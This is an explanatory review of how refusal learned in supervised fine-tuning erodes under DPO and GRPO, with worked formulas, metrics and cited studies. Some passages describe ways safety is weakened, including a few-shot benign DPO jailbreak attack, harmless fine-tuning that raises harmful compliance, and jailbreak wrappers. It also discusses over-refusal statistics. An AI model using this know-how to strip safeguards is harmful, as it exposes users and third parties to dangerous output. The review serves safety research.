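# How Refusal Erodes After Supervised Fine-Tuning: Direct Preference Optimisation and GRPO Compared

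## Training stages and how the loss of refusal is measured

In research on large language models, refusal means declining a request that would help someone do harm. Models do not reliably learn to refuse from the text they are first trained on, so developers teach them to, usually partway through training. Later training can weaken refusal, even when it covers a subject unrelated to safety, such as arithmetic. This loss is called refusal erosion. Researchers have measured it after two common kinds of later training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The two methods train the model on different material, and how much of the loss depends on that difference is an open question.

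### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a figure of about 6 trillion tokens for its 7-billion-parameter model. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text competently but may respond to a question with either an answer or a list of similar questions. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the base model into an assistant.

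Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. The model normally learns to refuse at this stage, because some of the prompts are harmful and their example answers decline. Safety examples can be a small share of the data. In the SFT mix for the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3, about 4% of the examples (89,642 of 2,268,468) come from three safety datasets.

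DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It is an offline method because the pairs are fixed before training starts. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how developers choose the pairs. For OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same family, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a pipeline in which GPT-4o scored candidate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not for harmlessness. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and the pipeline sampled the rejected one from the rest.

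GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring rule grades them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It is an online method because the answers come from the current model. GRPO is often used with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. RLVR describes the source of the reward, while GRPO is a way of turning rewards into changes to the model's weights. A developer can run GRPO on grades from another model, or do RLVR with a different algorithm.

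Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for OLMo 2, and Olmo 3 keeps it. Some open reasoning models from other developers went through SFT alone, and at least one went through SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning follows DPO, it starts from a model whose refusal behaviour DPO may already have changed, so a change in refusal during reinforcement learning is weak evidence of how GRPO would have changed the SFT model directly.

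### A loss that the training data do not obviously explain

The later stage often has no safety purpose, yet refusal falls. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give a clear example in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, using models of about 1 billion parameters. Their SFT data included a safety and refusal component, which taught the models the refusal they later measured. They then trained the models further, either by DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of answers with AI-assigned scores, or by GRPO on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers. Refusal fell under both. The preference pairs favour helpfulness, but there is no obvious reason for refusal to fall under the arithmetic task, because a correct divisor earns the full reward however the model would respond to a request for malware.

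Other behaviours can shift similarly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often OLMo 3 7B sycophantically sides with users. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through RLVR.

Some production pipelines, however, include safety data in later stages. The preference mix for Olmo 3's reasoning models has 11,881 prompts from the same three safety datasets used in SFT. Later training also does not always undo safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports safety gains that lasted through subsequent helpfulness training. But this is only indirect evidence about refusal, because the experiment tested models acting as agents with tools, mostly on legitimate requests that carry some risk in execution, with few requests that the agent should refuse outright.

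### Fine-tuning by customers is a separate question

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that customers can unintentionally make a released model less safe by fine-tuning it. After one pass over Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, the share of harmful test requests that received the worst grade of answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

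Later studies extended the finding. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, sentiment and code data. It treats the effect as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights during such fine-tuning and found that they drifted cumulatively towards those of a deliberately harmful model.

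This work shows that harmless data can be enough to weaken safety. It cannot show whether DPO or GRPO removes more refusal, because the customer's stage is itself SFT, in which the model imitates a new set of example answers. The starting point also differs, because Meta had trained Llama-2-Chat with several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback on safety data, so the behaviour that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened did not come from SFT alone. The narrower question here is how much of the refusal a model learns from SFT is lost when the developer then trains it with DPO or GRPO.

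### Refusal rate, erosion and protection

Three quantities, which Lu and colleagues define formally, make that question measurable. In words:

Refusal rate: R = (harmful prompts that the model refuses) ÷ (all harmful prompts in the test set)

Refusal erosion: E = R before the training stage − R after it

Protection: P = E of a comparison model − E of the model in question, both under the same update

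Erosion and protection are measured in percentage points. Positive protection means the model lost less refusal than the comparison model did. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 88% | 66% | 22 points |
| C | 96% | 66% | 30 points |

Model A lost 30 points and model B lost 22, so B's protection relative to A is 8 points. Testing the models only at the end would show B ahead by 6 points and understate its resistance, because B started 2 points behind. In general, the gap at the end equals the gap at the start plus the protection, here −2 + 8 = 6. The error is worse for model C, which finishes level with B and would get the same rating from an endpoint test. C lost exactly as much as A and finished ahead of it only because it started 6 points higher.

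Subtraction makes erosion figures hard to compare between models that start far apart, because a model that refuses 20% of harmful prompts cannot lose 30 points. In the example, A lost a third of its refusal and B a quarter, and a reader might reasonably prefer those fractions. Lu and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing models whose refusal rates after SFT are nearly equal. Very high refusal rates are also a problem. When they repeated the experiment from a checkpoint with far more pretraining, the models refused almost everything on one test set, which made erosion there uninformative, so they compared endpoints instead.

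Erosion is also a net figure, so a model that stops refusing 35 prompts in a hundred and starts refusing 5 others has an erosion of 30 points, the same as one that stops refusing 30 and starts refusing none. On a test set of 200 prompts, a refusal rate near 60% has a sampling margin of roughly 7 points either way, so a protection of 8 points from one run on one set of that size would be weak evidence. The figure would be more credible if it held across several test sets and repeated training runs with different random seeds.

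### The prompts

Lu and colleagues average refusal over three sets of harmful prompts. AdvBench has 520 prompts, mostly blunt instructions to do something plainly harmful. BeaverTails supplies questions from a larger dataset of human safety judgements. XSTest-unsafe has 200 prompts from a benchmark designed mainly to catch models that refuse innocent questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because they contain an alarming word. The unsafe prompts are harmful counterparts to those questions.

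The choice of prompt set can change the result severalfold. Under a single DPO recipe, one model in the study lost about 12 points on AdvBench and 52 on XSTest-unsafe, so an erosion figure is hard to interpret without the name of the test. Overlap with training data is another problem. Of the study's 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 196 also occurred in the source of the safety text used in one model's pretraining, and the main DPO results exclude them.

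Jailbreak tests wrap a harmful request in a role-play, a false justification or some other device meant to get past the refusal. StrongREJECT, a benchmark for this purpose, grades how specific and convincing the answer is as well as whether the model declined. This matters because some jailbreaks produce answers that sound compliant but contain nothing useful.

A model can achieve high refusal on harmful prompts by refusing everything, so over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, should be measured too. OR-Bench has a "Hard" part made up of safe or borderline prompts that look risky, and a "Toxic" part made up of prompts that a model should refuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, examines over-refusal and harmful compliance jointly. If a DPO stage lowers refusal on harmful and harmless prompts alike, part of the change may be a welcome correction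 of over-refusal. Protection against erosion can likewise come with more over-refusal. In Lu and colleagues' main comparison, the model that kept more of its refusal also turned away more harmless requests.

### The detectors

A person or, more often, a program decides whether an answer is a refusal. The simplest method is a keyword detector. Lu and colleagues use a list of ten patterns, including "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", and count an answer as a refusal if any of them occurs in the first 300 characters. This method wrongly counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then gives the instructions, and it counts refusals phrased in words not on the list as compliance.

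The keyword counts were checked against WildGuard, a trained classifier that judges refusal from the meaning of the response, and the two methods agreed on 97 to 99% of answers. This is reassuring for large differences but less so for small ones. Across five test sets, the choice of detector changed the estimated protection by at most 1.7 points, but on AdvBench that was the difference between an estimate of 3.1 points and one of 1.4.

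Other studies use a language model to judge harm directly. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and they report the average score and a "harmfulness rate", the share of answers that score 5. An answer that worsens from 1 to 4 raises the average but not the rate. Wang and colleagues use a continuous safety score from a reward model (a model trained to grade responses), which has no fixed conversion into refusals. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used several automated judges on open models and caution that absolute rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable. A 10-point change under a keyword detector is also not equivalent to a 10-point change under a harm judge, even on the same prompts.

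### Lower refusal, more harm and more successful attacks

Suppose model A from the table refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts before the later stage and 60 after it. Of the 30 prompts it no longer refuses, perhaps 20 now get vague, mistaken or off-topic answers, and 10 get usable instructions. Refusal has fallen by 30 points and harmful output has risen by 10. If each prompt is put inside a jailbreak, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts that get a harmful answer, might barely change if the jailbreak already worked on the original model, or it might rise by 50 points. The figures for plain prompts do not determine the ASR, and a different jailbreak would give a different one. Some studies count every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which makes ASR equal to 100% minus the refusal rate, so it adds no information about harm.

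Lu and colleagues' results show an example of the first gap. The model that kept more refusal through DPO differed at most weakly from its counterpart in how harmful WildGuard rated its answers. This may be because a model with 1 billion parameters can give little dangerous help whether or not it refuses, though the experiment does not test this. The results support a claim about refusal behaviour, but a claim about reduced harm would need other evidence.

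Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the answer, make the distinction even harder to draw. Latif and colleagues judge the visible reasoning and the final answer separately, because a model can write harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. They also report how often the model gives a final answer. Output that contains only reasoning is neither a refusal nor a harmful final answer, so missing answers can lower both the refusal rate and the unsafe rate.

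Such differences in evaluation can reverse a conclusion about the same model. In the developers' evaluation of the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3, the composite safety score rises from SFT to DPO. Latif and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and found that the model gave unsafe answers more often after DPO than before it.

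## How direct preference optimisation can lower refusal

DPO can lower refusal in at least two ways. Its loss depends only on the two answers in each training pair, so probability can move from refusals to a harmful answer that isn't in any pair. The pairs may also favour answering over declining, and the model may then generalise that preference to harmful prompts.

### The loss and its gradient

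Take a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Let π be the policy (the model being trained) and π_ref the reference policy, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. In two steps, the loss, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) sets out together with its gradient, is:

Δ = log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

L = −log σ(βΔ)

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, Δ, is how much the gap between the two answers has grown. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant, often 0.1, that scales Δ. At the start the two policies are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. *C2-DPO* (2025) points out that this is an ordinary classification loss, in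 which σ(βΔ) is the probability of picking the preferred answer over the rejected one.

The gradient is:

∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

Training moves the weights against this gradient, pushing the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor βσ(−βΔ) sets the strength of the push and shrinks as Δ grows. It shrinks slowly when β is 0.1. The odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one must grow about 22,000-fold before βΔ reaches 1, and even then the push has more than half its original strength.

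If both answers become ten times less likely, Δ and the loss stay the same. The loss therefore constrains neither answer's absolute probability, and it has no term for a third answer. DPO derives from an objective with a KL penalty, which penalises drift from the reference policy on every answer the model might give. The DPO loss compares the two policies only on answers in the data, so the reference policy constrains the trained policy less. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, restore some of that constraint in an online variant of their own method by estimating the drift from the current model's samples.

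*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) partly defends DPO. It proves that an answer outside the data with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability after training, and it suggests that the problem with such answers may be mild outside an artificial test case. The proof does little to rule out a loss of refusal, because a language model's output function gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.

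### A toy case

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful prompt in three ways. Two are refusals, which form the training pair, with one preferred and the other rejected. The third is compliance, which is not in the pair. The figures below are invented, with β set to 0.1.

| | Preferred refusal | Rejected refusal | Compliance | Total refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.693 |
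| After DPO, refusal lost | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.599 |
| After DPO, refusal kept | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.599 |

In the second row, Δ is log(0.45/0.50) − log(0.05/0.40), which is −0.105 + 2.079 = 1.974. The loss improves to −log σ(0.197) = 0.599, but total refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The third row has the same nine-to-one ratio between the refusals and therefore the same loss, but total refusal stays at 0.9. An explicit KL penalty would be larger for the second row, where the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.65 nats, than for the third, where it is 0.26.

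This shows what the loss permits, which may differ from what training does. If the model had an independent score for each answer, DPO would raise the score of the preferred refusal, lower that of the rejected one and leave that of compliance unchanged. The total probability of refusal would then rise to about 0.94 by the time the loss reached 0.599. In a real language model, all answers share the same weights, so an update that favours one refusal over another can also make compliance more likely.

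### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log probability of preferred answers while the loss is also falling. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as compliance in place of refusal.

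Their theory starts from how a model scores the next token. The model converts the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of the two. When each answer is a single token, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also gets a higher score.

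Similar answers are a problem because subtracting their vectors cancels what they have in common. Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (0, −1), which leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the preferred token. The paper proves that, in this one-pair setting, the preferred token cannot lose probability if the hidden embedding is frozen.

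For longer answers, the authors derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings across the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the two answers are more similar and predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and replaces varying coefficients with 1, although only about 69% of those coefficients are positive in practice. Because of these simplifications, the score needed an empirical test.

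The authors ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The probability of the preferred answers rose in the lowest-scoring groups and fell further as scores increased. Two simpler measures, one based on how many edits turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

They also trained three models on single prompts with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No", averaged over runs, was from 0.85 to 0.01. By the fifth training step, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40. But by step 25, most of the probability had moved to other spellings of "no", such as the lower-case form. The shift towards the opposite answer was brief here, so the damage could depend on when training stops.

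### When training to refuse lowers refusal

The safety experiment in the same paper used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two released models that already refused most harmful requests. Training used about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

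Because the models already refused often, both answers in the preference pair were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama. Refusal fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training aimed only at refusal, so it included no competing helpfulness data.

Training on the two-refusal pairs alone still lowered refusal. This is the best evidence that displacement is a cause, because that data contained no compliant answers for DPO to reward. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered refusal.

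As a remedy, they propose filtering the data by CHES score, adjusted for answer length. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which is fewer than 20 pairs, refusal rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but refusal fell when they kept more. A smaller dataset means fewer updates, which could explain a smaller loss of refusal but not a gain. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the preferred answer, to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusal less than filtering did.

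DPO also avoided the problem on "gold" pairs, each containing one refusal and one non-refusal written by a range of other models and labelled by humans. That result is harder to attribute to the pairs themselves, because the gold runs also used a learning rate one-fifth as large. The original runs used the largest rate that kept training stable, so a developer using a lower rate might see less erosion. Both models had already been through their developers' full post-training, so the experiment does not measure how much refusal a model straight out of SFT would lose.

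### What later work confirms and qualifies

Later studies suggest that displacement is a general feature of DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two answers in each pair and found that it gradually declined, so answers outside the pairs gained probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* shows that both answers can lose probability in Pythia-410M, a small model, on a standard preference dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a stronger effect, in which both probabilities tend to go to zero. Chen and colleagues still treat displacement as a problem to solve, and they cite the 2024 refusal result as an example of the harm. These findings are about probabilities, so the evidence that displacement reduces refusal still comes mainly from the 2024 experiment.

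Displacement is not inevitable. The low-scoring UltraFeedback groups and the gold pairs are counterexamples to an earlier argument, summarised in *MaPPO* (2025), that DPO must lower the probability of preferred answers.

Where the lost probability goes matters more for refusal than how much is lost. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a theorem under which it can shift to answers that were already likely before DPO. If the model firmly refuses a prompt, those answers would mostly be other refusals, so the shift would do little harm. Compliance should become more likely mainly on prompts where it was already nearly as likely as refusal. This fits a safety experiment in which models initially complied with a fifth to a quarter of the prompts, but testing the idea would require refusal rates for individual prompts.

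*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single DPO step on one preference pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. If the preferred answer is a refusal, DPO should make other refusals more likely too.

DPO can also teach refusal when the pairs contrast it clearly with compliance. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of building such pairs. The SFT model was unlikely to produce the refusals written by people, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. Training on refusals that the SFT model wrote itself, prompted by a system instruction, taught it to decline unsafe requests without those side effects. Training on a model's own answers therefore does not lower refusal by itself. The model also wrote its own answers in Razin and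 colleagues' experiment, but most pairs there contrasted one refusal with another.

### Helpfulness preferences that spread to harmful prompts

Most preference data compare answers on general quality, and judges often prefer a full answer to a cautious one. When the preferred answer complies and the rejected one declines, the gradient directly lowers the probability of declining. Refusal of harmful prompts then falls even without displacement, provided that the effect generalises from the training prompts.

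Razin and colleagues' simplified model suggests how it could carry over. Suppose DPO trains on a pair for one prompt, x₁, and we want its effect on the first token z of an answer to another prompt, x₂. Through the token vectors, the log probability of z changes in proportion to:

(1 if z is the preferred token, −1 if z is the rejected token, 0 otherwise) − π(y⁺|x₂) + π(y⁻|x₂)

multiplied by the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. Let x₁ be a harmless prompt for which the pair prefers "Sure" to "Sorry", and let x₂ be a harmful prompt on which the model starts with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%. The expression is −0.2 for "Sorry" and +1.8 for "Sure". If the model represents the two prompts similarly enough for the inner product to be positive, training on the harmless prompt lowers refusal on the harmful one.

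The same expression is close to zero for "Sorry" when both answers in the pair comply and neither answer's opening is likely on the harmful prompt. Under this model, pairs that contrast answering with declining should therefore cause most of the loss of refusal, while pairs of helpful answers that differ in quality should cause little through this mechanism.

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of such spread. Training on a few harmless pairs, presented as a correction of over-refusal, lowered refusal on harmful prompts that were not in the data. The pairs deliberately targeted refusal, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary helpfulness data.

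Ordinary data can also include examples that explicitly teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found several in Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. It also tested the base, SFT and DPO models and found that safety worsened through DPO. This is consistent with the helpfulness route, but the comparison does not show that those examples were the cause.

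DPO on general helpfulness data does not always lower refusal. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) started from Tülu 2, an SFT model with a safety score of 91.8, and ran DPO on different parts of UltraFeedback. The full set of about 61,000 pairs left the score at 91.9. Pairs built on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT, lowered it to 87.5, and those from UltraChat to 89.9. The choice of prompts mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Lu and colleagues did find that refusal eroded after DPO on UltraFeedback, so knowing which dataset was used is not enough to predict the result.

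Displacement lowers the probability of the preferred answers and can lower refusal even when every answer in the data is a refusal, as in the two-refusal runs. The helpfulness route needs preferred answers that comply, and it can lower refusal while those answers become more probable. An SFT term should therefore reduce displacement but could lower refusal further through the helpfulness route, because it would reinforce compliant answers. A study could separate the two routes by running DPO on helpfulness pairs and tracking both the probability of the preferred answers and refusal on unseen harmful prompts. If refusal fell while the preferred answers became more probable, displacement of those answers could not be the explanation. Without these measurements, a fall in refusal after UltraFeedback training could come from either route or both.

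### A near-perfect margin and no change in behaviour

DPO can also fit refusal pairs almost perfectly without making the model refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) documents a case from a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The run used the first generation of the model, which complied with harmful requests before DPO and so had little refusal to lose. Each pair contrasted a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer, and β was 0.1.

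After 153 training steps, the model ranked the preferred answer higher in nearly every training pair, and the average margin, βΔ, was 1.03. The odds of the refusal over the harmful answer had grown about 30,000-fold since training began. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts when it wrote its own answers. With so few prompts, the true refusal rate could be as high as 19%, but one might expect a rate much closer to 100% from a margin that large.

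Displacement does not explain the result. The logged reward for the preferred answers, which were refusals, was +0.85. This reward is β times the gain in log probability, so with β = 0.1 the gain was 8.5, and the refusals had become roughly 5,000 times more likely.

Menezes and colleagues argue that training measures the probability of two complete, given answers, while free generation depends on which token the model chooses first. If each of the last 21 tokens in a 22-token refusal rises in probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and the first stays as unlikely as before, the log probability of the whole answer rises by about 8.5, but the model still almost never begins a refusal. The explanation could therefore account for the numbers, although the reported averages do not show which tokens became more likely.

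Two other DPO attempts also failed, one of them on the second-generation model with about 28,400 pairs from another developer. That model could still learn to refuse, since further SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful and general examples, raised its refusal rate on 218 held-out prompts from about 1–3% to 97.2%. The authors suggest that DPO had too little data to overcome a strong tendency to comply.

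A milder version of the problem appears in *MCP Safety Training* (2025), which used DPO on 4,410 preference pairs to teach models to refuse harmful tool-use requests that look innocent. No model refused more than 25% of these requests before DPO under the strictest count, and the best model still refused only a third afterwards.

### What a DPO training curve can show

Training software commonly logs the loss, the margin, the share of pairs ranked correctly, and separate rewards for the preferred and rejected answers. The first three show whether the model is learning to distinguish the two answers in each pair. The toy case and the Manacá run show why none of them can substitute for a refusal rate.

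The reward for the preferred answers is more informative, because a negative value means that displacement is happening on the training data, but it doesn't show where the probability has gone. The table compares three Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs with the Manacá run, whose figure is calculated from the logged reward.

| Run | Change in log probability of preferred answers | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, original pairs | −48.1 | Fell from 74.4% to 33.4% |
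| Razin and colleagues, filtered pairs | −27.7 | Rose |
| Razin and colleagues, original pairs with SFT term | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Menezes and colleagues, own-model pairs | +8.5 | 0 of 16 prompts after training |

In the filtered run, the preferred refusals became less likely while the model refused more often, presumably because other refusals took their place. A rise or fall in the probability of preferred answers therefore does not predict whether the model will refuse more or less often, even when every preferred answer is meant to be a refusal. This probability is even less informative with general helpfulness data, since the pairs may include no harmful prompts. To measure how DPO has changed refusal, a developer has to sample answers to harmful prompts outside the training set, both before and after DPO.

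## How GRPO can lower refusal or leave it intact

GRPO trains a model on answers it has just generated, so the reward can directly lower refusal only on prompts where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, and where complying scores higher. Arithmetic prompts rarely meet that condition. A loss of refusal during arithmetic training is therefore mostly a side effect of weight changes that improve arithmetic but also alter the response to harmful requests. The mathematics of GRPO describes the direct effect well, but it does not determine how large the side effect is, or even whether it lowers or raises refusal.

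### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by replacing the critic with the average reward of a group of answers.

If a group has G answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and answer i earns a reward of rᵢ, its advantage is that reward standardised within the group:

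Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 answers to an arithmetic problem are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 when computing the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54.

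Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of the answers is correct:

correct answers: A = √[(1 − p)/p]

wrong answers: A = −√[p/(1 − p)]

GRPO gives the rarer outcome in a group the larger advantage in absolute value. A single correct answer among eight has an advantage of +2.65, and a single wrong one has −2.65. In a group of two with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, so the group works much like a preference pair in which the model wrote both responses.

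The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of answers with negative ones. It maximises:

J = average of min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The average runs over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers in the group. For each token, ρ is its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the old policy, which generated the answers. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ far from 1. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a token in a correct answer more than 20% likelier than it was at sampling doesn't increase the objective any further.

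Clipping limits each step but not the whole run, because the algorithm replaces the old policy whenever it samples a new batch. A one-token answer could lose a fifth of its remaining probability in each of ten rounds and end at about a tenth of its original probability. The KL penalty limits total drift because its reference policy stays fixed. GRPO estimates this penalty from the sampled answers, so the penalty covers only the training prompts.

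Averaging over tokens also gives each token in a short answer more weight. The first token of a 20-token refusal gets 25 times the weight of the first token of a 500-token answer with the same advantage. If refusals score below the group's average, GRPO should quickly suppress their opening words. Some variants of GRPO change this averaging.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether the answers are all correct or all wrong. The group then affects the update only through the KL penalty and any other regularising terms.

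This weakens GRPO as a method of safety training, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They trained reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. If p is the probability that an answer is safe, the chance that a group contains both kinds is:

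P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Half of the eight-answer groups in the study were entirely unsafe, so the reward gave no training signal on the prompts where it was most needed.

Adding safety prompts to a GRPO run does little to protect refusal in advance, because groups in which every answer is safe give no signal. If the model refuses 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight are all-safe. The reward discourages compliance only when a compliant answer turns up, but the correction is then strong, because one unsafe answer among eight has an advantage of −2.65.

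Chen, Zhang and colleagues also describe "unsafe diversification", in which a model stays unsafe on difficult prompts while its unsafe answers become more varied. They attribute it to the entropy bonus, a term that some GRPO recipes add to reward variety. When all advantages are zero, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus together favour a flattened version of the reference policy:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

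λ_KL and λ_H are the strengths of the two terms. If they are equal, α is 0.5, and the probabilities of two unsafe answers change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. The theorem assumes that every answer the model can give is unsafe. If the model could also give a rare refusal, flattening the distribution would make that refusal more likely, so the entropy bonus does not by itself favour harmful answers.

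Ordinary GRPO improved safety in three of the four models in the main comparison. The study's average error combines harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks with over-refusal on a fourth. In Qwen3-8B, GRPO lowered this error from 19.6% to 15.5%, compared with 17.9% for a DPO version. In Qwen3-4B, the error rose from 22.6% to 24.9% because harmful answers on StrongREJECT increased from 8.3% to 32.0%, although the other two harm benchmarks improved.

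Three general-purpose fixes for zero advantages did no better than ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Giving the model a written safe answer to imitate helped much more. In a test that started from a partly modified GRPO, this raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts during training from 24.3% to 49.7%. A model that almost never refuses a prompt seems to need an example it didn't generate itself, which SFT provides.

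### Why a task reward might leave safety unchanged

Training on arithmetic or code has no safety reward to lose. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a theoretical reason to expect such training to leave safety intact. They analyse the policy that maximises:

expected success − β KL(π‖π_ref)

In their analysis, the model first picks a path r, a pattern for the answer, and then writes tokens that follow it. For a given prompt, each path has a fixed probability of success, g(r), and a fixed probability of being safe, s(r). Training changes how often the model picks each path but not how it writes tokens once it has picked one.

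Give each path the weight w(r) = exp[g(r)/β], and let E mean an average over paths under the reference policy. The optimal policy picks paths with probability:

p*(r) = p_ref(r) w(r) / E[w]

Substituting β log w(r) for g(r) turns the objective for any policy q into β log E[w] − β KL(q‖p*). The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p*, so p* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

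The safety rate under this policy is E[sw]/E[w]. Subtracting the original rate, E[s], gives the safety drift:

drift = (E[sw] − E[s]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but their proof gives an equality. Safety falls when the paths with larger weights tend to be less safe and rises when they tend to be safer.

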